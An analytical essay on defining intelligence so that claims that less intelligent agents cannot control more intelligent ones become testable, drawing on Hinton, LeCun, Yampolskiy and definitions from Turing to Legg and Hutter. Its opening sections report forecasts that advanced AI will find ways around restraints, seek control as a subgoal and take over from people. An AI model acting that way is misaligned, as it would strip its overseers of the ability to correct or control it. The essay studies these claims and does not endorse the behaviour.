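# Defining intelligence so that claims about who controls whom can be tested

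## The claim that the less intelligent do not control the more intelligent

The control claim is that the less intelligent of two agents does not control the more intelligent one, or does so only rarely. An agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully describe as pursuing goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Roughly, one agent controls another when the second agent's behaviour reliably follows the first agent's goals and would change if those goals changed. The claim is familiar from arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because it gives a reason to expect that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. It also applies to agents other than machines, such as a minister and her civil servants or a shepherd and his dog.

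Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, gave the claim its best-known recent form on 12 August 2025, in a speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one. He drew a practical lesson from it. Companies that try to keep AI systems submissive will fail, he thought, because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around the restraints. Developers should try to build something like a maternal instinct into them, so that they go on caring about people once they are the stronger party. (Whether a crying baby controls its mother or merely influences her is open to dispute.)

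Hinton repeated to Zhao (2025) that a baby and its mother are the only example. But in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, which *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes, he asked for cases where "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered that there were none. The word "much" makes the question depend on how large the gap in intelligence is, not just on which party is more intelligent. Kantrowitz's answer is odd because, if the baby counts as an example at all, it also counts here, since few pairs in ordinary life differ more in intelligence than a mother and a newborn.

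Several replies to the Las Vegas speech did not address its factual claim. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, told Egan that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim head of OpenAI, wanted collaborative relationships between people and machines. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubted that a maternal instinct exists, since mothers often learn the bond with a child over time. This objection is a problem for Hinton's remedy, but a baby could still get its way with a mother who had learned to care.

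Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has long disputed the claim. *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in 2019, sets out his objection. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that intelligence does not supply the goal. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. As counterexamples, they give two very intelligent animals: female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but give no measurements for this. Steven Pinker had earlier separated goals from intelligence in much the same way, in a passage reproduced in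 *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016).

LeCun also argued, in a post that Futurism quoted, that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves and that most people have no trouble leading such a group. He expects people to be able to lead smarter machines too. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to diligent research assistants who may be better at solving problems than the scientists who direct them, and adds that "we will still be their boss."

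Hinton's speech in Las Vegas pointed to a gap in the argument about drives. He expects a capable system to seek control as a subgoal, a step towards whatever else it is trying to do. A machine could therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake, just as a person with no interest in money still needs some. LeCun's answer, in ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), was that machines will want to dominate only if people hardwire the desire into them, which does not address subgoals. The two men disagree less about what to build. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own plan for systems that can act only towards objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans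 and empathy.

### Four versions of the claim

Part of the difficulty is that the disputants are not all arguing about the same sentence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to pull the chains of reasoning out of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, 1,943 conclusions in all. Speakers stated about nine in ten of their factual premises aloud. They left nearly 40% of their definitional premises unspoken. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes over existential risk turn mainly on causes and forecasts, but they also point to differing conceptions of intelligence and control underneath. People who leave such conceptions unspoken can easily slide between at least four claims:

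1. The rarity version: cases in which a less intelligent agent controls a more intelligent one hardly exist.
2. The gap version: the larger the gap in intelligence, the lower the chance that the less intelligent agent is in control, other things equal.
3. The threshold version: beyond some gap, control by the less intelligent agent is impossible.
4. The takeover version: the more intelligent agent ends up in control.

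Hinton's remark about mothers and babies fits the rarity version. A year later, at the same conference, he defended something closer to the gap version. Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton expected systems to gain "more and more ability to escape control" as they get smarter. His comparison of future AI systems to an adult who bribes a three-year-old with candy fits the takeover version.

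Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Koçak and colleagues set against LeCun, comes closest to the threshold version. He holds that the problem of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is unsolvable in the long run, and he compares a permanent solution to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, in a system that rewrites itself. This is an argument against a permanent guarantee of control, but people can have control without such a guarantee, just as they can use a bridge that nobody can guarantee will stand forever. The argument also rests mainly on complexity and self-modification rather than on a difference in intelligence, and a program with little intelligence could have both.

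To distinguish the versions of the claim, suppose agent B is more intelligent than agent A. Let *d* be the gap in intelligence between them, and let *r* be everything else that affects who controls whom, including money, legal authority, allies, and what each agent wants. Let *p*(*d*, *r*) be the probability that A controls B.

- On the rarity version, the average of *p* over the pairs that actually exist is close to zero.
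- On the gap version, *p* falls as *d* grows while *r* stays fixed.
- On the threshold version, there is some gap *D* such that *p* is zero whenever *d* is larger than *D*, whatever *r* may be.
- The takeover version concerns a different probability, that B comes to control A.

None of the first three versions implies either of the other two. If *p* drops from 0.6 at small gaps to 0.4 at large ones, the gap version is true and the rarity version is clearly false. If *p* is 0.01 at every gap, the rarity version is true and the gap version is false. If *p* halves with every extra unit of gap, it keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the gap version can be true when the threshold version is false. The threshold version can be true and the rarity version false if almost every existing pair lies below the threshold and control by the less intelligent is common among those pairs. *p* could also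 be zero at every gap without any takeover, because two agents may leave each other alone, as a hiker and the crows she walks past do.

### What would count against each version

A claim is testable when someone can describe in advance an observation that would count against it. Universal claims are the easiest to refute because a single counterexample is enough. Anyone who accepts that babies control their mothers must therefore reject the claim that no less intelligent agent ever controls a more intelligent one. Hinton's own claim is also universal, except that it allows mother and baby as the only example. One further example would refute it, such as a boss who demonstrably controls a more intelligent assistant.

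The same boss does not refute the rarity version, which allows exceptions. Evidence against that version has to come from counting. A researcher would choose pairs by a rule that ignores who is in control, such as taking every manager and direct report in a large firm, then work out who is more intelligent in each pair and find that the less intelligent one is in charge in a sizeable share of them. The percentage that counts as "hardly exist" also has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise a defender can call 5%, or 15%, hardly any.

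Hinton's challenge to name examples is a poor substitute for this count because unremarkable cases, such as a boss with a cleverer assistant, do not come to mind. LeCun's examples of leaders and their advisers are the strongest part of his reply, and they suggest that the count might be high. They are still only candidate cases, because he measured nobody's intelligence.

The gap version is harder to refute, and no single case can do it. A comparison of many pairs that differ in *d* and are alike in *r* would count against it if the less intelligent agent were in control as often at wide gaps as at narrow ones. LeCun's example of leaders is not such a comparison. A president has an office, a budget and legal authority that her adviser lacks, so other things are far from equal. The example of the baby is no better as evidence, since most mothers want what is good for the child. It shows at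 most that a large gap does not determine who is in control when the stronger party cares about the weaker one.

The threshold version can be tested by observation only if its defender names the threshold. Suppose someone finds a clear case of control across a gap of 40 points on some agreed scale. This refutes the claim if the named threshold was 30. If no threshold was named, the case shows only that it lies at 40 or above, and the defender can keep raising it as new cases are found. A defender who doesn't name the threshold therefore needs a proof.

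The takeover version is also hard to refute, because "ends up" sets no deadline and a takeover that has not happened yet may still come. With a deadline, researchers could test it by following pairs of agents for, say, ten years and counting how often the more intelligent agent has gained control by the end. If the claim is that this always happens, a single pair in which it hasn't refutes the claim. LeCun's point about drives matters most for this version, because an agent that does not want control may never try to gain it.

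### Working definitions, proxies and scales

All of these tests need a working definition of intelligence, which is a rule for deciding which agents are more intelligent. The rule doesn't have to capture what intelligence really is, just as doctors can define fever as a temperature above a certain threshold without explaining the nature of illness. But it must not count holding power as itself a sign of intelligence, or the claim becomes true by definition.

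In practice, people nearly always apply the rule using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for intelligence such as a test score or the length of a program's memory. The choice of proxy can decide the result before anyone examines a case. LeCun remarked to Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. If chess skill is the proxy, every such gadget is more intelligent than its owner, who can switch it off whenever he likes. That would quickly refute the rarity version. Hardly anyone would accept this refutation, because hardly anyone believes that chess skill alone tracks intelligence across people and machines.

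That belief about chess is an informal judgement of validity. A proxy is valid to the extent that it tracks the thing it stands for, and researchers validate it by gathering evidence that it does. They might check whether people with higher scores also do better on unfamiliar problems outside the test, and whether different tests rank the same people in the same order. This evidence applies only to agents of the kind they checked, so a test may be valid among adults but worthless for comparing an adult with a dog or a chess computer.

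Errors in a proxy can also produce false evidence against the claim. Suppose the more intelligent agent is in control in every pair, and the test ranks one pair in five in the wrong order, regardless of who is in control. A researcher using the test will then report that the less intelligent agent is in control in 20% of pairs. Errors can also produce false support for the claim. If rich families buy their children both coaching for the test and seats on company boards, high scorers will tend to be in control even if intelligence has no effect on who gains control.

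In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried to build a simple version of the proposal with the roles reversed. He asked whether a less capable "mother" network can raise a more capable "child" network to care about third parties. In a small simulated world, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The result may be useful for building safe systems, but it is not evidence about the control claim. Balogh notes that he did not measure whether the child was more capable than the mother, so nobody knows which network was more intelligent or by how much.

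Saying which of two agents is more intelligent requires only an ordinal scale, but saying by how much requires an interval scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. You can't tell from them whether the winner finished a second or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences can also be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is smaller than the step from 20 to 35, and it remains smaller after conversion to Fahrenheit.

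The rarity version requires only that agents be ranked by intelligence. To count the cases in which the less intelligent agent is in control, a researcher has to know which agent in each pair is less intelligent, but not by how much. The same is true of the takeover version.

Testing the gap version requires more than an ordinal scale, because it involves comparing the sizes of gaps in intelligence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo score 10, 20 and 35 on one test, and 10, 30 and 35 on another. Both tests put them in the same order, so they are equally good as ordinal scales. On the first test, the gap between Ann and Ben is smaller than the gap between Ben and Cleo (10 points against 15), but on the second it is larger (20 against 5). Now suppose that Ann controls Ben, but Ben does not control Cleo. Control then fails across the wider gap on the first test, as the gap version predicts, but across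 the narrower gap on the second. Whether the same facts about control fit the gap version therefore depends on numbers that an ordinal scale leaves arbitrary.

A ranking is enough to compare a few gaps. Because Ben ranks between Ann and Cleo, Ann is further from Cleo than from Ben on any scale that preserves their order. This works only when both members of one pair rank within the range spanned by the other, which rules out most of the comparisons researchers would want to make, such as comparing the gap between a manager and her analyst at one firm with the gap between a manager and his analyst at another.

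A threshold defined by the size of the gap in intelligence requires at least as much, as well as a scale that extends high enough to measure that gap. If a gifted student and a superintelligent machine both get full marks on a test, the measured gap between them is zero.

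## What philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists mean by intelligence

There is no standard definition of intelligence. In the 1980s, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts and got two dozen definitions, according to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024). Hinton and LeCun disagree about how intelligent today's machines are, as well as about whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves. Hinton believes that large language models (programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it) are intelligent and understand language as people do. LeCun has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a household cat. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) thinks such verdicts conflict because people apply one word to different facets of intelligence, such as behaviour and reasoning. He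 suggests that using separate words for the facets would make the debates more precise.

Testing the control claim requires comparing the intelligence of two agents that may have little in common, so having separate words is not enough. A useful definition has to specify what to measure, and ideally the same measurement would work for a crow, a company and a computer program.

### Behaving like an intelligent person

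In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, which let him avoid defining intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

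Turing's imitation game measures how often interrogators mistake a machine for a person. It can't assess animals such as crows, which can't type. A company would pass easily by asking an employee to answer the messages, while a program could fail by being too capable, for instance by multiplying long numbers instantly. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's. He answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence, but failing is only weak evidence against it. The test also can't rank agents above the human level, since the best possible result is to be indistinguishable from a person.

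Interrogators can also be gullible. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out words such as "father" and answered with stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block, a philosopher, therefore removed the interrogator from the definition. In his revised version, an agent is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has no intelligence. A large team writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. When someone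 types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. Block credits the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster", because any cleverness it displays is the team's.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He supports this with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence that he is good at chess.

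Block's example rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, though people sometimes take it to show more. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine's processing lacks. He accepts that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. He also accepts that an intelligent being could think differently from people. If Martians behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

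Some philosophers reject even this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Block argues that failing to answer a question about this morning's news would not show that the machine lacks intelligence, because an intelligent person can also be ignorant of the news.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person typing has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, and takes 30 turns. The team has to prepare for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block anticipates the complaint that his machine is possible only in a strange sense. Its impossibility in practice doesn't save the definition he was attacking, because a definition has to hold in imaginary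 cases too. But it matters a lot for testing. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorised answers the best argument against such tests, but another paper by the same author is titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If such machines are indeed impossible, a long and unpredictable conversation remains good evidence that the other party is not just looking up replies.

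A fixed test can be passed without reasoning, by looking up the answers. The Standard Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns, has 60 items, so a list of 60 answers is enough for full marks.

Block's example has less bearing on the control claim than one might expect. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and says this is not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. He also extends the example to a robot that acts in every possible situation as an intelligent person would, again by looking up what to do. If that robot were held in a prison, it would plan escapes, flatter the guards and notice unlocked doors exactly as often as the person it imitates, so it would be just as hard to control. Yet on Block's concept the robot has no intelligence, so the guards would be more intelligent than it even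 if it kept outwitting them. Someone who wants to know who controls whom therefore has good reason to define intelligence by what agents can do, as long as the tests are too varied to pass by looking up answers in a list.

### A common factor in test scores

Psychologists have mostly studied intelligence through test scores. Their central finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be good at remembering strings of digits and rotating shapes in their heads. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different abilities at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general factor, which he called *g*.

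In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is *w* × *g* + *s*. Here *g* is the person's general ability, *w* is the weight that the test gives it, and *s* is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and all quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Two tests with weights of 0.7 should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and *g* should account for 49% of the variation in scores on each. In many real test batteries, the general factor accounts for a similar share, 35 to 50% of the variation.

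Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think it arises from the speed at which the brain processes information. Others deny that it causes anything and think abilities form a network in which each strengthens the others, which would produce the same correlations between test scores. The dispute matters less here because on either view a person's overall score summarises how well they do on a wide range of tests.

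In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring offered a way round the dispute by remarking that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. This is an operational definition, which identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes passages in which Boring admits that the definition is narrow and presents it as a place to start "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". People often cite the remark, however, as a joke or a confession of failure. Boring also thought that no test measures pure intelligence, because every item calls for some special ability too, but he expected these abilities to cancel out when testers add up the scores.

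Boring's definition makes it easy to say which of two people is more intelligent, but under it the test can't be wrong. If a badly designed test gives high marks for knowing the rules of cricket, then knowing them is intelligence. Block makes the same complaint about people who define intelligence as passing Turing's test, since they treat a measuring instrument as infallible. It is safer to use the score as a proxy for intelligence and keep asking how valid it is.

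A general factor can't be used to compare the intelligence of different species, or of people and programs. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, as well as in language models. In one of the studies that Gignac and Szodorai describe, Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 language models on 22 tasks and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation, a much larger share than in people. But a general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. The finding about dogs means that a dog that does well on one task tends to do well on others. It doesn't show that dogs, people and programs all have some amount of the same thing. If a dog scores far above the average dog and a woman scores far above the average woman, they have the same position in their own groups, but we can't infer from this which of them is more intelligent.

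IQ scores have the same limitation, because testers calculate them from the distribution of human scores. An IQ of 130 means a score two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average for people of the same age. Chen points out that the scale might hide large differences between machines, so that a rise from 50 to 55 could be a major advance for a program. The scale isn't stable among people either. Average performance has risen by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and many researchers doubt that intelligence has risen that much. Chen adds that a person who can't take the test because of illiteracy or trouble communicating may be more intelligent than someone who takes it and does badly, and the same may be true of a crow.

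### Achieving goals

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Lewis Terman, who worked on early IQ tests, thought of intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems, and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter found three common features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success in reaching goals, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, which they have also expressed as a mathematical formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They regard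 learning and understanding as implicit in this definition, since an agent without them would do poorly in unfamiliar environments.

A researcher who adopts this definition would put agents in many situations and record how often they reach their goals. The definition applies to agents as different as a crow trying to get at food, a company trying to sell its products, and a chess program trying to win. Legg and Hutter's summary doesn't mention brains, language or consciousness, so a researcher can measure a company's success without first settling whether the company thinks.

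This breadth makes intelligence hard to measure. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, observes that the measure of success depends on the task. A self-driving car might be judged by how long it takes to reach its destination, but that measure is no use for a program that diagnoses diseases. Anyone who wants an overall score has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts, and there is no agreed way to do that.

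Another problem is that agents achieve goals by many means besides intelligence. Chen imagines an ordinary man sitting inside a robot that is extremely strong, fast and precise. He can now achieve goals he couldn't before, but it would be odd to say that the robot has made him more intelligent. Similarly, of two companies with equally able staff, the one with a billion dollars in the bank will achieve more of its goals. If wealth counts towards intelligence, a rich employer may count as more intelligent than a brilliant but penniless assistant, which would remove a likely counterexample to the control claim.

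One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection avoids this problem. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which excludes physical strength and wealth. To measure that part, a researcher would have to give both agents the same body and budget, or estimate how much these affect the results. Other definitions in the collection make the problem worse. Anne Anastasi's, for example, includes whatever abilities a person needs for "advancement within a particular culture". In a culture where advancement means gaining power, this comes close to counting power as a sign of intelligence.

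Motivation also makes intelligence hard to test. Chen discusses an experiment in which children could have a marshmallow now or more of them later. A child who doesn't like marshmallows has no reason to wait, however good she is at planning. Chen also notes that the result alone doesn't show whether a child who waited had foreseen the benefit or just got lucky. Repeating the test can help with the second problem, since a child who keeps gaining in many different games of this kind is probably not guessing, but it doesn't help when a child doesn't care about the reward. Gignac and Szodorai try to address motivation by defining intelligence as the most an agent can do rather than what it typically does. They report a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they usually engage in intellectual activity. A study of control should make the same distinction, because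 an adviser can be brilliant without ever having tried to run the office.

### Learning and doing

Suppose that two programs play a card game equally well, but one needed 50 hands to learn it and the other needed five million. Most people would probably think the first program more intelligent, even though the two score the same on a measure of success. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that fits this judgment. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. Priors matter because the first program's quick progress is much less impressive if programmers built most of the winning strategy into it.

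To apply Chollet's definition, a researcher measures how much skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience. Biologists can do this with a crow, and engineers with a program, by counting the attempts each needs to master a new puzzle. It is harder to adjust for priors, meaning what the agent started with. A crow hatches with tendencies such as pecking at things, and nobody knows how to express these and a program's built-in rules in the same units. It isn't even clear what a company's priors are. Hiring an experienced chemist could count as gaining experience or as changing what the company started with.

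Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of human intelligence. Their preferred model of human abilities includes efficient learning as one of 17 broad abilities. Their evidence includes a task in which people see two lines very briefly and have to say which is longer. A typical healthy adult needs to see the lines for about 45 milliseconds. The task requires almost no knowledge and no learning, yet people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests (the correlation between viewing time and test scores is about −0.5). This is a reasonable argument against equating human intelligence with learning, but it is less persuasive when applied to very different kinds of agents, because people don't consider a camera intelligent for detecting a difference in length within a millisecond.

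The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, argues that the word "intelligence" covers two separate properties, the ability to learn and the ability to do things. People call children intelligent for the first and adults for the second. An expert with amnesia that prevents new memories may remain highly skilled while learning nothing. In ordinary people, learning and doing always go together, but in AI they are typically separate. Developers train and test a system before releasing it, and after that it may learn nothing permanent from its users. Drexler also thinks of intelligence as a resource people can draw on rather than as an entity with a will of its own, though he accepts that powerful AI agents are possible.

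The distinction can reverse a ranking. A novice who learns quickly is more intelligent than an expert with amnesia if intelligence means the ability to learn, but less intelligent if it means skill. The distinction also affects the one exception Hinton allows, a baby controlling its mother. The mother can do almost everything better than the baby, so she is clearly more intelligent if skill is the standard. The answer is less obvious if learning is the standard, since infants acquire their first language rapidly and with little instruction. Nobody has measured mothers and babies on Chollet's terms, with the necessary adjustments, so the baby might still come second. But anyone who cites the pair as a case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent is relying on a definition based on what agents can already do.

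### One definition for unlike agents

Gignac and Szodorai sought a single definition of intelligence for people and machines. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes, which include attention, vision and hearing. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace these processes. In their operational version, the goal is an unfamiliar standardised task with answers that testers can score objectively.

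The word "new" is important in this definition because practice can turn a test of intelligence into a test of expertise. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after around 250 hours of practice, but their intelligence had not increased tenfold. In other research, people who trained on digits did not even get better at remembering letters. Asking whether a question is new to Block's machine is also more useful than deciding whether the machine really thinks. Its programmers have prepared an answer to every question, so no question is new to it, and its replies are no evidence of intelligence on this definition.

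Developers often train AI systems on the same kinds of problem that they later use to test them, and sometimes on the same items. For this reason, Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had mostly shown achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. They were judging the evidence available then, and new results on unfamiliar problems could overturn their conclusion. The definition will remain hard to apply, because a task is new only relative to an agent's history. A researcher can keep a puzzle away from a crow, but it's much harder to find out whether a company trained its language model on text that included something like the puzzle.

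The two halves of the definition also leave out some agents. A crow is neither a person nor an artificial system, although one could easily write a third version for animals. A company fits neither half because it reaches its goals through people, computers and the arrangements between them. Gignac and Szodorai name the processes to keep human thought distinct from computation. That distinction seems unnecessary for ranking different kinds of agents, and the definition would cover more of them if it left the processes out.

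The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo takes a more neutral approach in "Intelligent Behaviour", an article in the journal *Erkenntnis*. He looks for intelligence in flexible behaviour and judges it without a human standard. He requires a definition to be neutral about an agent's species and about whether it evolved or was built. Turing's test and IQ scores fail these requirements. A researcher who wanted to measure flexibility could disrupt what an agent is doing and see whether it finds another way. She might block the crow's usual route to its food, cut off the company's main supplier, or change the format of the program's data. She could test all three agents this way, but it would be hard to make the disruptions equally severe. For example, it is not obvious whether a crow that gets around a fallen branch has done better or worse than a company that survives a strike.

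Gignac and Szodorai use bird migration and suntans to argue that intelligence is not the same as adaptation to the environment. Flying south for the winter solves a problem very well, but birds do it partly by instinct, so success is not enough to show intelligence under a definition that requires flexibility. A test of flexibility would look at what birds do when their usual solution stops working.

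Chen's paper compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction. It chooses among them using standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who asked that a scientific definition stay reasonably close to the ordinary concept, be exact, lead to useful laws and measurements, and be as simple as the other three aims allow. Zoologists, for instance, adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales, contrary to older usage, because it is more useful in science. Carnap thought such a definition should be judged by whether it is more useful than its rivals, and that it made no sense to ask whether it was correct. By these standards, IQ scores work well for people but badly for machines, because developers can train machines on the test. Complex problem solving is a simple idea, but nobody has an exact measure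 of complexity that applies to all agents. Chen prefers his own proposal, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

Carnap's approach suits the control claim, but Chen's preferred definition may not. Chen wanted a general way of comparing people with AI systems. Being in charge is one way to benefit from good predictions, so the second half of the definition may count power as a sign of intelligence. A narrower definition may be more useful even if it captures less of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

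| Definition of intelligence | What a researcher would measure | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in conversation | How often interrogators mistake the agent for a person | Anything that can exchange messages; no ranking above the human level |
| A common factor in test scores (*g*) | Overall performance on a varied set of tests, relative to a group | People; other species and programs only within their own group |
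| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Rate of success over many tasks | Crow, company and program, once someone has chosen the tasks and allowed for strength and money |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Skill gained per unit of experience, adjusted for prior knowledge | Crow and program; unclear for a company |
| Maximal capacity to achieve new goals | Best performance on unfamiliar tasks with objective scoring | People and programs; a crow or a company only with changes to the wording |
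| Flexible behaviour, with no human standard | Recovery when the usual way of doing something stops working | Crow, company and program, if the disruptions are equally severe |

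## How the choice of tasks changes who counts as more intelligent

When a definition ranks agents by how well they achieve goals, the ranking can change with the tasks used and the weight given to each. This is called task-dependence. Suppose a manager does better than her assistant on one reasonable set of tasks and worse on another. The pair is an example of a less intelligent agent controlling a more intelligent one only if intelligence is measured on the second set. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid arbitrary choices by including every task and deriving the weights from mathematics rather than from any culture.

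### A score over all computable tasks

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats a task as an environment that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of its responses.

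To score an agent, take its expected reward in each computable environment, multiply it by 2 to the power of minus the environment's complexity, and add up the results. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ), the complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program has weight 1/32.

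Some weights have to be larger than others, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for following it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

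On this definition, a chess program is not very intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a high reward in the chess environment, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of what it has tried and what reward followed. LeCun's $30 chess gadget would score low for the same reason, so it would no longer be a counterexample to the control claim.

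*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. This is understandable, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success at simple tasks makes up most of intelligence. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less.

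### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a few characters are enough to describe the game, while in other languages a programmer has to spell out the rules. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and corresponds to the programming language in this example.

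Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 5 bits long, and on another they are 5 and 3 bits long.

| Weights of the two environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116 | 0.2/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.050 |
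| 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 ≈ 0.041 | 0.2/32 + 0.8/8 ≈ 0.106 |

A scores more than twice as high as B on the first machine, and B more than twice as high as A on the second. Each earns 1.0 in total, so they would tie with equal weights. With unequal weights, the agent that scores higher on the more heavily weighted machine counts as more intelligent.

Any reference machine can run another machine's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. This limit does little to keep rankings stable. A translator of only 100 bits could shrink an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and in the example a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

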